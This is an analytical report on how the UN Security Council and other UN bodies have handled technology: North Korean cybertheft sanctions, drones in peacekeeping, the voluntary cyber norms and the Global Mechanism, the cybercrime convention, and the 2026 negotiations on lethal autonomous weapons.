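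| 2022 | $630 million to more than $1 billion | Panel, March 2023 |
| 2017 to 2023 | About $3 billion, in 58 suspected attacks | Panel, March 2024 |
| 2024 | About $1.2 billion | Monitoring team, October 2025 |
| January to September 2025 | About $1.65 billion | Monitoring team, October 2025 |

The estimates are rough because the panel relied on governments and security firms, which used different methods. Its March 2024 report cited one unnamed government's assessment that cybercrime paid for 40% of North Korea's weapons of mass destruction programs. Even if the true share was half that, cybertheft had become a serious weakness in sanctions designed around coal, oil and shipping.

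The United States tried to close the gap in May 2022 with a draft resolution that responded mainly to North Korean missile tests. The draft would have added the Lazarus Group to the sanctions list, describing it as a hacking group linked to North Korea's main intelligence agency. It also called on states to stop North Korean hackers from operating on their territory, such as by sending them home or closing associated businesses. It urged North Korea to follow the voluntary norms for cyberspace that the General Assembly had endorsed.

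Thirteen members voted for the draft on 26 May, and China and Russia vetoed it. Security Council Report says the passages on cyber activity had strong support during the negotiations. Some members worried about the practical consequences, so the drafters made clear that expelling hackers and closing businesses were only examples of what states could do. China and Russia objected mainly to any further sanctions on North Korea.

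The draft would have connected a sanctions regime to one of the General Assembly's voluntary norms, that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. Because the passage used "calls upon", it would probably still have been a recommendation. Listing the Lazarus Group would have had more force, because all states would have had to freeze its assets.

The United States had also held a thematic briefing on technology and security on 23 May, three days before the vote. That was too late to explain the draft's cyber passages, since by mid-April the United States had already circulated a version that would have blacklisted the Lazarus Group. The panel's reports are a much better explanation, because they gave the negotiators years of specific cases to work from, which a general debate about cyber threats could not.

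On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the annual renewal of the panel, with 13 members in favor and China abstaining. Russia had wanted an expiry date for the sanctions themselves, but it also had a more immediate interest in ending the panel, which was investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. The panel closed at the end of April, leaving the sanctions and the committee that oversees them in place but without independent experts to report violations.

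South Korea held an Arria-formula meeting on cyber threats one week after the veto and held its open debate that June, but neither restored the panel. In October 2024, South Korea, the United States, Japan and eight other states announced the monitoring team instead. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Its second, that October, covered cybercrime, including the theft of roughly $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

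The team can publish without Russian or Chinese consent. But it has no UN mandate, and its members are all American allies or close partners, so governments that distrust the United States can dismiss its findings more easily than the panel's. The team exists because of Russia's veto. The thematic meetings may have helped keep attention on North Korean theft, but the team's member governments had already been following it for years.

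### Technology in other sanctions regimes

Other expert bodies have given the Council similar detail. The team that monitors the ISIL and al-Qaida sanctions reported that al-Shabaab, a Somali armed group, used AI to translate its messages and was experimenting with 3D-printed drone parts. ISIL tried using AI-generated documents to get past identity checks. The experts on Libya described possibly autonomous weapons used there in 2020. By March 2026, none of this had led to sanctions aimed specifically at AI.

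The Haiti sanctions show how the Council can sometimes address a new technology without a new resolution. Gangs there bought commercial drones for surveillance and to coordinate attacks. The arms embargo does not specifically cover such drones, but the experts pointed out that anyone supplying them to the gangs could be assisting criminal groups and so already meet the criteria for sanctions. That reading still needs agreement in the sanctions committee, where members can disagree.

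### Drones and digital tools in peacekeeping

In November 2012 the rebel group M23 captured Goma, a city in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, despite the presence of UN peacekeepers. On 27 December Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon wrote to the Council with options for strengthening the mission, including surveillance drones. The Council's president replied on 22 January 2013 that members had taken note of the plan. They wanted the UN to use drones case by case and to leave open the legal and financial questions that other UN bodies were still considering.

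In March the Council adopted resolution 2098, instructing the mission to use drones, among other means, to watch for arms and fighters crossing the eastern border. The Secretariat had proposed the drones after a military defeat created demand for them. The mission flew its first one that December, almost three years before the first thematic meeting on the list.

The exchange of letters also made the decision easier. Members took note of one use in one country rather than negotiating a general position on surveillance technology, and the resolution then referred back to the letter. Governments with doubts about surveillance could accept this one use without accepting drones everywhere.

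Later digital reforms followed the same pattern. In June 2014 the Secretariat commissioned an expert panel, which concluded in December that peacekeeping was "well behind the curve" and proposed a more systematic approach. In 2015 missions began using a database to record incidents and identify dangerous areas, and in 2018 they began using a system to assess their own performance. Unite Aware, a mapping platform that combines incident reports, patrol plans and video, was first tested in the Central African Republic in 2019. In March 2020 the Council took note of the Secretary-General's work on a strategy for new technology in peacekeeping. The Secretariat published the strategy in August 2021.

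India held its open debate on peacekeeping technology in the same month. The debate produced a statement and probably drew attention to the strategy, but neither the debate nor the statement can have caused a reform that the Secretariat had been preparing for more than a year. India also announced support for introducing Unite Aware in four missions, which is a more concrete effect than most briefings have had. That support came from India's willingness to contribute, which holding the presidency may encourage because the state wants something to announce.

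Drones have since become a threat to peacekeepers as well. Drones carrying explosives attacked UN troops in the Congo in February 2024. On 13 December 2025, a drone attack on a UN base in Kadugli, Sudan, killed six Bangladeshi peacekeepers. The Council condemned the attack in a press statement six days later. The Secretariat asked for counter-drone equipment in its budget proposal for 2026. Here too, an attack and an operational need prompted action more directly than any debate did.

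### Whether briefings provide wording for later decisions

Supporters of thematic meetings can reply that these comparisons measure the wrong kind of effect. Diplomats prefer wording their governments have already accepted, so a meeting might matter because they reuse its language years later. The wording on drones in three counter-terrorism texts shows that such reuse happens.

| Text | Terrorist uses of drones |
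|---|---|
| Resolution 2617, December 2021 | "attacks against, and incursions into, restricted commercial and government infrastructure and public places" |
| Delhi Declaration, October 2022 | Attacks against critical infrastructure and public places; illicit trafficking |
| Presidential statement, September 2026 | Attacks against, and incursions into, critical infrastructure, soft targets or public places; trafficking in drugs and arms |

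The 2026 statement seems to combine the resolution's "incursions" with the declaration's references to critical infrastructure and trafficking. The wording may have come from an intermediate text, but the similarity is strong. The Delhi meeting therefore probably prepared language that the full Council used almost four years later.

None of the 28 thematic meetings can be linked so clearly to a Council decision. The best candidate is Peru's informal dialogue on drones in July 2019, two and a half years before resolution 2617. Peru chaired the Counter-Terrorism Committee at the time, so a link is possible. However, the Council had mentioned drones in resolution 2370 two years before the dialogue, and the committee's staff had published a warning about them in May 2019. The drone paragraph in resolution 2617 cites other sources, including a set of good practices on terrorist drones known as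 the Berlin Memorandum.

It also cites the collection of good practices on infrastructure that resolution 2341 led to. The Council adopted that resolution after Ukraine's informal meeting of November 2016, so the meeting has a documented but thin connection to the wording on drones that the Council adopted five years later.

Wording can also pass from documents about particular operations to thematic texts. In his 2012 letter about the Congo mission, Ban used "force multiplier", a common military term, to justify specific equipment. In India's 2021 statement, the Council applied the term to technology in general.

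The briefings' influence is harder to judge on disinformation about peacekeepers. On 12 July 2022, during Brazil's presidency, the Council adopted a presidential statement on how missions communicate with the public. Later that year it addressed disinformation in its mandates for Lebanon, the Central African Republic and the Congo. The statement may have helped standardize the mandates' language. But the Council had already raised the problem that May, in a mandate for the disputed Sudanese border area of Abyei. Violent protests against the Congo mission in late July, in which civilians and peacekeepers died, gave members a more urgent reason to act.

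The two technology statements of 2021 and 2024 have had little visible effect on later decisions. No later text in Security Council Report's compilation repeats the "force multiplier" line or the promise to consider science "more systematically". But the compilation is preliminary, and the 2024 promise is recent. To make reuse more likely, Security Council Report has proposed that the Secretariat maintain a reference document of agreed language on technology, like the one on the protection of civilians that the UN's humanitarian office first compiled in 2002.

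## Rules for state conduct in cyberspace

States negotiated the UN's rules on cyber operations in the General Assembly, where Russia introduced the first resolution on the subject in 1998. The Assembly only asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on information security that year, but it has kept the subject on its agenda ever since. The Security Council held its first meeting on cybersecurity in 2016.

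### Expert groups and working groups

Between 2004 and 2021, six Groups of Governmental Experts studied state conduct in cyberspace. Each needed consensus to issue a report, and two failed to reach it, in 2005 and 2017. In 2010 the experts recommended that states exchange views to reduce the risk of misunderstandings, according to Dominioni's history *Confidence-building measures* (2026). *The new United Nations mechanism on cybersecurity*, from the Berlin think tank interface, lists the later milestones: in 2013, agreement that international law applies in cyberspace; in 2015, eleven voluntary norms; and in 2021, guidance on carrying out those norms.

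Talks in the 2017 group broke down over how to apply existing international law to cyberspace. Some experts wanted to spell out how self-defense and the laws of war apply there, and others thought that doing so would legitimize military operations in cyberspace. The next year the United States proposed a sixth expert group, and Russia proposed an open-ended working group that every UN member could join. The General Assembly approved both, and they worked in parallel from 2019 to 2021.

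The rivalry did less damage than it might have, because the expert group and the working group both reached consensus in 2021. The Assembly then dropped the expert groups and continued with a second working group, chaired by Burhan Gafoor of Singapore. Russia got the format it preferred, and the United States and its allies kept the norms they wanted.

The second working group started in 2021 and continued through Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It still agreed on three annual reports and a final one, according to the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2026). States adopted the final report on 11 July 2025, in "a geopolitical environment that has become very challenging" (United Nations, 2025). Its main result was agreement on a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism.

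### The eleven norms

Eight of the 2015 norms are things states should do, and three (c, f and k in the table) are things they should not do.

| Norm | What states agreed they should do |
|---|---|
| a | Cooperate to make cyberspace more stable and to prevent harmful practices |
| b | Consider all relevant information about an incident, including how hard attribution is |
| c | Not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts |
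| d | Exchange information and help each other prosecute terrorists and criminals |
| e | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression |
| f | Not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, contrary to international law |
| g | Protect their own critical infrastructure |
| h | Respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack |
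| i | Protect supply chains and prevent the spread of malicious tools |
| j | Encourage people to report software vulnerabilities responsibly |
| k | Not attack another state's computer emergency response teams, or use their own teams for attacks |

Norm (f), on damaging critical infrastructure, is the closest to a ban on cyberattacks, but it applies only under three conditions. The operation must be contrary to international law, so a government can argue that its own was a lawful act of war or a lawful response to someone else's breach. The damage must be intentional, which can be disputed when malicious software spreads beyond its target. The infrastructure must also be critical, and each state decides for itself what qualifies.

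Spying generally falls outside this norm because copying files damages nothing. Breaking into a power company's network and waiting probably does too, since on a strict reading an intruder would break the norm only by using the access to cause harm. The United States has accused Chinese hackers of gaining such access to American utilities to prepare for a future conflict, which China denies.

The territory norm (c) covers only what a state "knowingly" allows, so a government does not have to watch every network in its country. Under the 2021 guidance, a government that learns of a harmful operation should take reasonable steps within its means to stop it. The norm also refers to "internationally wrongful acts", a term lawyers normally use for the conduct of states, so an ordinary criminal gang's attack may not count. The Moscow Times (2021) reported that the FBI blamed hackers in Russian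 territory for attacks on the Colonial oil pipeline and the meat company JBS. Even if Russian officials knew about these hackers, Russia could argue that the norm did not apply.

Under the norm on requests (h), a state should respond when another state asks for help with an attack on its critical infrastructure, or asks it to stop such attacks coming from its own territory. It may reply that it cannot help. *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy*, published by the Moscow think tank PIR Center, reports that after meeting President Biden in June 2021, President Putin said Russia had answered every official American request about cyber incidents and that the United States had ignored every Russian one. Outsiders cannot check this claim, because governments rarely publish such requests.

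The two governments then held talks on cybersecurity, and in January 2022 Russia arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil, saying it had acted on American information. The talks ended when Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. The episode suggests that Russia could act on such requests when it had a political reason to, so the norm seems to describe good relations more than it causes them.

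### The Council's part in the norms

The experts finished the eleven norms in the summer of 2015, and that December the Assembly called on states to be guided by them. The Council did not hold its first cyber meeting until 28 November 2016, so its briefings could not have produced the norms.

At the Council's June 2021 debate, Russia's UN mission instead credited the initial list of rules to Russia's own 2018 General Assembly resolution. That resolution came after the Council's first meeting, but it largely reworked the 2015 norms, and there is no sign that the meeting prompted it.

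The 2021 guidance is slightly more likely to have been influenced by the Council's meetings. The experts agreed on it in May 2021, a month before the Council's first open debate on cybersecurity but after three informal meetings. Estonia helped organize two of those meetings and also had an expert in the group. The simplest explanation for any overlap is that Estonia promoted the same ideas in both places.

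The Council's June 2021 debate appears to have done little to strengthen the norms after states agreed on them. Speakers reaffirmed them, and the French trade minister, Franck Riester, promoted an action plan for getting them respected. But France and about 40 other states had already proposed such a plan in the Assembly's working group in October 2020, so the debate publicized an idea that was already under negotiation. The plan later became one of the sources of the Global Mechanism. The debate could not have introduced the norms to many governments, since every UN member could join the working group.

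No text that the Council is known to have adopted endorses the norms. Estonia dropped its 2021 draft statement, and China and Russia vetoed a 2022 draft resolution on North Korea that referred to the norms. Russia said in the 2021 debate that it would oppose any attempt by the Council to reopen what the Assembly's groups had agreed.

The convenors had modest aims. Estonia wanted to improve understanding of cyber risks and promote existing rules, and South Korea's 2024 joint statement also supported the existing norms. In July 2026 South Korea suggested ransomware and critical infrastructure as topics for the Global Mechanism. Both had come up at its 2024 Council debate, which may reflect some continuity, but attacks on hospitals and utilities would have prompted both suggestions anyway.

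### Whether states keep the norms

No UN body checks whether states follow the rules. In 2024 the working group agreed on a voluntary checklist, which can help a government organize its own work but not judge what other governments do. Most of the evidence on compliance therefore comes from governments that accuse each other.

| Date | Incident | Norm at issue | Accused state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2015 | Power cuts in Ukraine | Infrastructure | Russia, by Ukraine and the US |
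| May 2017 | WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals | Infrastructure, though intent is unclear | North Korea, by the US and Britain |
| June 2017 | NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine to companies worldwide | Infrastructure | Russia, by the US, Britain and others |
| May 2021 | Ransomware at Colonial Pipeline | Territory | Russia, for harboring the hackers |
| Oct 2021 | Petrol stations disabled across Iran | Infrastructure | Israel and the US, by an Iranian official |
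| Feb 2022 | Satellite modems disabled as Russia invaded Ukraine | Infrastructure | Russia, by the EU, US and Britain |
| July 2022 | Government systems in Albania | Infrastructure | Iran, by Albania |

These accusations have not been proven in court, and Russia, Iran and North Korea have denied those against them. The evidence against Russia is the most detailed. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and the attacks on Ukraine's power grid, naming the officers and their unit. The first power cuts began on 23 December 2015, the same day the Assembly called on states to be guided by the norms.

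Russia's behavior does not appear to have changed much after 2015, even though a Russian expert had sat in the group that wrote the norms. The National Security Archive (2023), at George Washington University, records a 2014 warning by the security company FireEye about hackers who planted malicious software on targets including Polish energy firms and Ukrainian government agencies. Researchers connect the same hackers to the power cuts and NotPetya.

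Paul Meyer of ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, welcomes the permanent forum but thinks technology and great-power rivalry have "outpaced" the norms (Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*). This criticism is milder than saying the norms have failed. A norm that some states break can still be useful if it gives the others a shared standard for objecting. Ukraine made this argument at the Global Mechanism in July 2026, when its delegate called public accusations and sanctions "a joint protest against malicious behavior".

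Ukraine was answering Russia's complaint that Italy had mentioned attacks on Ukrainian civilian infrastructure but not Ukrainian attacks on Russian civilian infrastructure. Neither Russia nor Ukraine defended attacking civilian infrastructure, but I would not give this much weight as evidence for the norms, because governments denied sabotage long before 2015.

Settling the dispute over the norms' effect requires knowing how states would have behaved without them. More lists of incidents will not show this, because they omit attacks that states decided against. Destructive attacks on infrastructure between major powers at peace seem to be rare, but fear of retaliation or the value of keeping access to a network for spying could explain that just as well. The norms have clearly not restrained Russia in its conflict with Ukraine, and whether they have restrained anyone elsewhere is unknown.

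Governments also draw opposite lessons from the breaches. Russia's delegation emphasized in July 2026 that it wants legally binding agreements, according to the Russian association NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Cuba told the same session that voluntary measures were only a useful tool in the absence of a binding instrument. Kiribati, by contrast, wanted to carry out the eleven existing norms before negotiating new ones.

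Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a particular problem for its argument for a binding treaty, because the UN Charter's ban on the use of force was already binding and Russia invaded anyway. A treaty on cyber operations would face the same problem, as well as the difficulty of proving who carried out an attack. It might still help in smaller ways, for example by defining critical infrastructure or what counts as a proper request for help.

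### The directory of contacts

The working group's most practical product is a directory in which each state names a diplomat and a technical office for other governments to contact about a cyber incident. Experts mentioned national contacts in their 2013 report and proposed a directory in 2015. Russia took up the idea in the working group. In July 2022, *Statement by Chargé d'Affaires of the Russian Federation Dmitry Polyanskiy* called direct communication between the responsible authorities "a strategic and urgent issue". Within days, states agreed to set up the directory.

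This came 13 months after the Council's open debate, so it passes the timing test, but it fails the text test because Dominioni's timeline of the directory runs through the Assembly's expert and working groups and includes no Council meeting. The idea also predates the Council's meetings on cyberspace, and the working group would very likely have adopted it without them.

The directory opened on 9 May 2024 with contacts from 92 states. The number reached 121 by January 2026, and Russia put it at 125 that July, or about 65% of UN members. The UN's disarmament office tests the contacts by emailing them and asking for a reply within 24 hours. In March 2025 it helped run the first simulation exercise. States have not yet agreed on a standard form for messages.

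Governments have used the directory, but not always smoothly. At the Global Mechanism's July session, Germany said a state it did not name kept sending it the same request, even after Germany's cybersecurity agency had confirmed receipt and suggested involving a second authority, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. Australia warned against "overwhelming national points of contact", which suggests that other states have had similar problems.

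Russia made the opposite complaint, that some capitals ignored its requests for political reasons, especially capitals that accused other states of cyberattacks without proof. Neither Russia nor Germany named the other, so they may or may not have been describing the same correspondence. Either way, listing contacts in a directory does not make recipients trust the governments that write to them.

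There is less evidence that the directory works in an emergency. When Tonga's health system was attacked in 2025, its delegate said, help came through established relationships with partners, and Tonga later named the culprit jointly with Australia and New Zealand. The Dominican Republic likewise said direct technical cooperation had been key in a ransomware crisis in its region. It said measures like the directory could build the trust for such help but were not necessarily suited to real-time response. It also wanted the UN to share the results of the email tests, since a listed contact may not answer at night.

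Outsiders can currently see how many states have joined, but not how many reply. Russia also complained of "dead contacts", so publishing the response rates is one of the few reforms that both Russia and a critic of commitments that exist only on paper might accept.

### The Global Mechanism's first year

The Global Mechanism, which the General Assembly endorsed in resolution 80/16, has no end date and works in five-year cycles. All states meet annually for the first four years of each cycle and hold a review conference in the fifth. Two thematic groups work between the annual meetings, one on specific security problems and the other on building countries' capacity to deal with them. States make all decisions by consensus.

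The Mechanism began with two days of organizational talks in March 2026. States elected Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador, as chair for 2026 and 2027. Russia did not oppose her but objected to the procedure that had cleared her candidacy in advance, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments* records that the talks ended without agreement on an agenda or on who would lead the thematic groups. Global Partners Digital (2026), a London-based rights organization, worried that progress would slow if states took consensus to mean unanimity.

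By the first full session, from 20 to 24 July, López had appointed the leaders of the thematic groups herself. China objected that in more than two decades of cyber talks nobody had appointed such facilitators without consensus. Germany thought the chair was entitled to make the appointments. Kiribati, without taking sides, asked for a quick settlement because small states were least able to bear months of procedural delay (United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026)).

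States agreed on the agendas for the 2026 and 2027 sessions, but they had blocked 50 of the 92 companies, research groups and other organizations that applied to take part, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026). A single state could exclude an applicant without giving a reason. Many of those excluded run networks or investigate attacks, so diplomats may be discussing incidents without the people who understand them best.

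López closed the session by asking for flexibility, saying that consensus could not become "an endless negotiation over every word of an initial proposal" (United Nations, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, 2026). She planned to circulate a program for the thematic groups in late August. The groups are due to first meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA.

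EU Cyber Direct, a research project on European cyber diplomacy, points out that the Mechanism, being permanent, lacks the deadline pressure that helped the old working groups agree on reports before their mandates ran out. I think the review conference is a weak substitute, because it can change how the Mechanism works but will not end it. Realistic success in the first cycle would be a directory whose contacts answer and some shared guidance on ransomware, rather than new norms.

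The Council could help with some of this without making rules. Security Council Report has recommended that the Council and the Mechanism hold regular exchanges. These would at least let members connect a particular attack to standards their governments have already accepted.

### The cybercrime convention

States have also written a binding treaty on cybercrime without the Security Council. Russia proposed it, and in December 2019 the General Assembly voted to start drafting it over the objections of the United States and the European Union. Both preferred the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention. The Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime without a vote in December 2024.

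According to Security Council Report, 72 states signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime when it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 and 26 October 2025. Signing alone does not bind a state to the treaty, which takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification. The treaty requires states to outlaw offenses such as breaking into computer systems and to help each other obtain electronic evidence. Rights groups and technology companies objected that its evidence provisions reach well beyond cybercrime and could help governments pursue critics abroad.

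The convention deals with criminals, so it does not settle what governments may do in cyberspace. It overlaps with the directory because it provides for its own 24-hour network of contacts. Vanuatu told the Mechanism in July that in small administrations, "the same handful of officials" often have to handle all these channels.

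## Autonomous weapons

The Security Council has never devoted a meeting to autonomous weapons. Security Council Report lists none in its March 2026 study, and the formal technology meetings since then had other subjects. Speakers have raised these weapons at meetings on AI, but states have negotiated on them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, with some pressure from the General Assembly. Autonomous weapons are therefore the closest thing to a comparison case, because the UN has dealt with them without dedicated Council briefings.

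### From expert meetings to a draft text

The Convention's parties first held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017 and has since taken on a more ambitious task.

| Year of decision | Who meets | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Informal meetings of experts, 2014 to 2016 | Discuss the questions the technology raises |
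| 2016 | Group of Governmental Experts, from 2017 | Build on the expert meetings |
| 2023 | The same group, 2024 to 2026 | Formulate elements of an instrument, by consensus |
| 2026 | The same group, 2027 and 2028 | Elaborate the instrument, binding or not |

The group first produced eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in November 2019. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states should check whether a new weapon is legal before adopting it. The principles are not legally binding, add no new prohibitions, and do not specify how much human control is enough.

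The talks then stalled. The Review Conference of December 2021 agreed on little more than further meetings. In March 2022, days after invading Ukraine, Russia blocked the group's agenda, so delegates could only meet informally.

The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* that the 2023 mandate was the group's first to last three years. The mandate called for a report by the 2026 Review Conference, preferably by the end of 2025. In den Bosch put forward a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on. The group still met formally for only ten days a year. The Convention's annual meeting in November 2025, which set the dates for 2026, lasted 31 minutes, according to the disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will.

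### What the draft would ban and what it would regulate

The *Rolling text* of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (version of 18 December 2025) distinguishes weapons that nobody may use from weapons that states may use within limits.

The draft would ban the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, for example because they are inherently indiscriminate. States would refrain from making, acquiring or transferring such weapons, except for a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures. The draft would also ban any use in which the effects of an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires.

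All other autonomous weapons would remain legal, subject to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To ensure such judgement and control, states should limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out on its own. A weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including by learning during the operation. States should also test these weapons under realistic conditions and guard against automation bias, the tendency of operators to trust a machine too readily.

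Most of the ban repeats existing law, since an inherently indiscriminate weapon is illegal whether a person or a machine guides it. The newer provisions are in the regulated category and are usually recommendations, worded with "should". One is to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects". Read literally, this would rule out autonomous attacks on soldiers, which campaigners want to ban outright. But a state could ignore the recommendation without breaking any rule.

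### The September 2026 compromise

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch put on record on the last day that the group understood this definition to depend on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose or main function. He also distinguished between a particular formation that personnel have picked out and a class of targets from which the machine chooses. A system that makes that choice falls within the definition.

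EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the definition leaves a good deal unresolved. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a weather station that only supplies data to a missile battery. Without that phrase, a sensor in a large military network might count as part of an autonomous weapon because it could contribute to an attack. States might then have to review the legality of equipment that people wouldn't ordinarily call a weapon.

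Supporters of a treaty made concessions to reach consensus. Early in the final week, Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, and to keep its paragraph on human control. Austria later said that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Three days after the adoption, Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

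Although other parts of the text weakened, the provision on legal reviews became stronger. In December the text only recommended that states conduct these reviews, but by the last day it stated that they "must" do so. Turkey immediately qualified its acceptance, saying that the word reflected only obligations each state already had and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Other governments accepted the same paragraphs as the beginnings of a treaty, so governments that had agreed on the wording still disagreed about its purpose.

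### What the Review Conference decided

The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work would continue, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting held the following week. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate and warned that another round of discussion would settle nothing. Russia wanted the group to "remain a forum for discussions" and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. China asked for a mutually acceptable mandate, which left its position unclear.

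The conference ended on 21 November 2026, a day late, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the group instead received 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol to the Convention or a voluntary framework. The United States had favored voluntary norms, and Russia had raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough.

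The Convention's consensus rule covers the decision to start negotiating as well as the final text, so any one of the 128 parties can stop the others from drafting a treaty, whereas in most treaty-making an opponent can only refuse to join. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Lex International, a Geneva-based funder, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations.

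Support for moving ahead had grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) calculated that by August 2026, 66 of them were parties to the Convention, just over half of all parties. During the Review Conference the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, which would probably have been enough to move ahead under majority voting.

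The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. Both assessments are reasonable, because Russia had asked for a forum for discussions and accepted one that will draft an instrument, but the opponents kept their veto over a treaty.

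This concession may have been made partly because supporters can negotiate elsewhere. After the Convention's parties failed to agree on strong rules for landmines and cluster munitions, sympathetic governments negotiated bans outside it, in 1997 and 2008. Russia told the preparatory meeting that discussing autonomous weapons in other forums would be "counterproductive", so it evidently prefers to keep the subject where it has a veto. But the major military powers mostly stayed out of the landmine and cluster munition treaties, and an autonomous weapons treaty without them would leave out many of the leading developers.

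### The General Assembly's resolutions

Austria took the subject to the General Assembly in 2023. The table shows how many states voted for, voted against or abstained on each of the first three resolutions.

| Year | Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | The Secretary-General to collect views and report |
| 2024 | 79/62 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Open consultations in New York |
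| 2025 | 80/57 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | The Convention's parties to complete the elements |

Votes in favor fell each year in the First Committee, while the full Assembly's total was higher in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023. Attendance explains part of this, so small differences in the totals are weak evidence about support. The American vote is more informative, since the United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the third, after the change of government in Washington. Russia opposed all three.

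Ninety-six countries attended the consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025. The meetings gave a say to the more than 60 UN members that are not party to the Convention, and covered human rights, ethics and the spread of these weapons to armed groups, which had received less time in the Geneva talks. Participants had no power to negotiate. That autumn the Assembly asked the Convention's parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation", which sent the main work back to Geneva (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

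The General Assembly could go further and convene a conference to negotiate a treaty. A conference it convened adopted the treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, over the opposition of every nuclear-armed state. Several governments that vote for the resolutions on autonomous weapons would probably hesitate to take that route again, because they want the United States, Russia and China to join any agreement.

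### The Secretary-General's 2026 deadline

António Guterres asked for a treaty by 2026, but drafting is due to last until the end of 2028. The Convention's protocols on blinding lasers and on explosive remnants of war each entered into force about three years after adoption. At that pace, a binding protocol adopted in late 2028 would take effect around 2031.

Guterres put the deadline to the Council on 18 July 2023, at its first meeting on AI. He published it two days later in a policy paper, *A New Agenda for Peace*, so he had clearly settled on it before the Council met. In October he repeated the appeal with the president of the ICRC. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons that December, but the timing is weak evidence that the Council meeting influenced it, because states were already pressing the issue. Austria had delivered a joint statement for 70 states in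 October 2022, and Costa Rica had hosted a regional conference in February 2023 that called for a treaty.

The deadline may have helped campaigners by giving them a date to hold governments to, but governments never adopted it. In the September 2024 Pact for the Future, they called for urgent discussions on an instrument without naming a year. The expert group did have to report in 2026, but that was because the Convention holds a Review Conference every five years.

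Guterres returned to the Council on 24 November 2026, three days after the Review Conference ended. Xinhua reported that he repeated his call for states to launch negotiations urgently. Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, addressed the same debate (ICRC, 2026). Neither speech could have affected the mandate that the parties had just adopted. A Council meeting a month earlier would have been early enough to influence it, though the permanent members include the two main opponents of a treaty.

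### The weapons reported in Libya

The Council received one prominent report of autonomous weapons in use, in March 2021, from the panel of experts that monitors its sanctions on Libya. The report described fighting a year earlier, when forces of the UN-recognized government in Tripoli drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating troops and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge to its target. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

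The panel had not established that a machine had killed people autonomously, though news coverage soon presented this as possibly the first such case. The word "or" leaves open whether ordinary drones carried out the attacks, and "remotely" would normally suggest a human at the controls. The panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 or give evidence that one had selected its own target in combat. The manufacturer, STM, said an operator had to approve attacks on people. The panel's account is better evidence that the weapon had reached Libya despite the arms embargo than of how it was used there.

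The Council renewed the panel's mandate in April 2021, but it held no meeting on the finding and adopted no rule on autonomous weapons. The embargo covered the Kargu-2 whether or not it was autonomous, so the Council did not need to decide that question. This made it easier for members to treat the report as a sanctions matter and gave them no reason to discuss human control.

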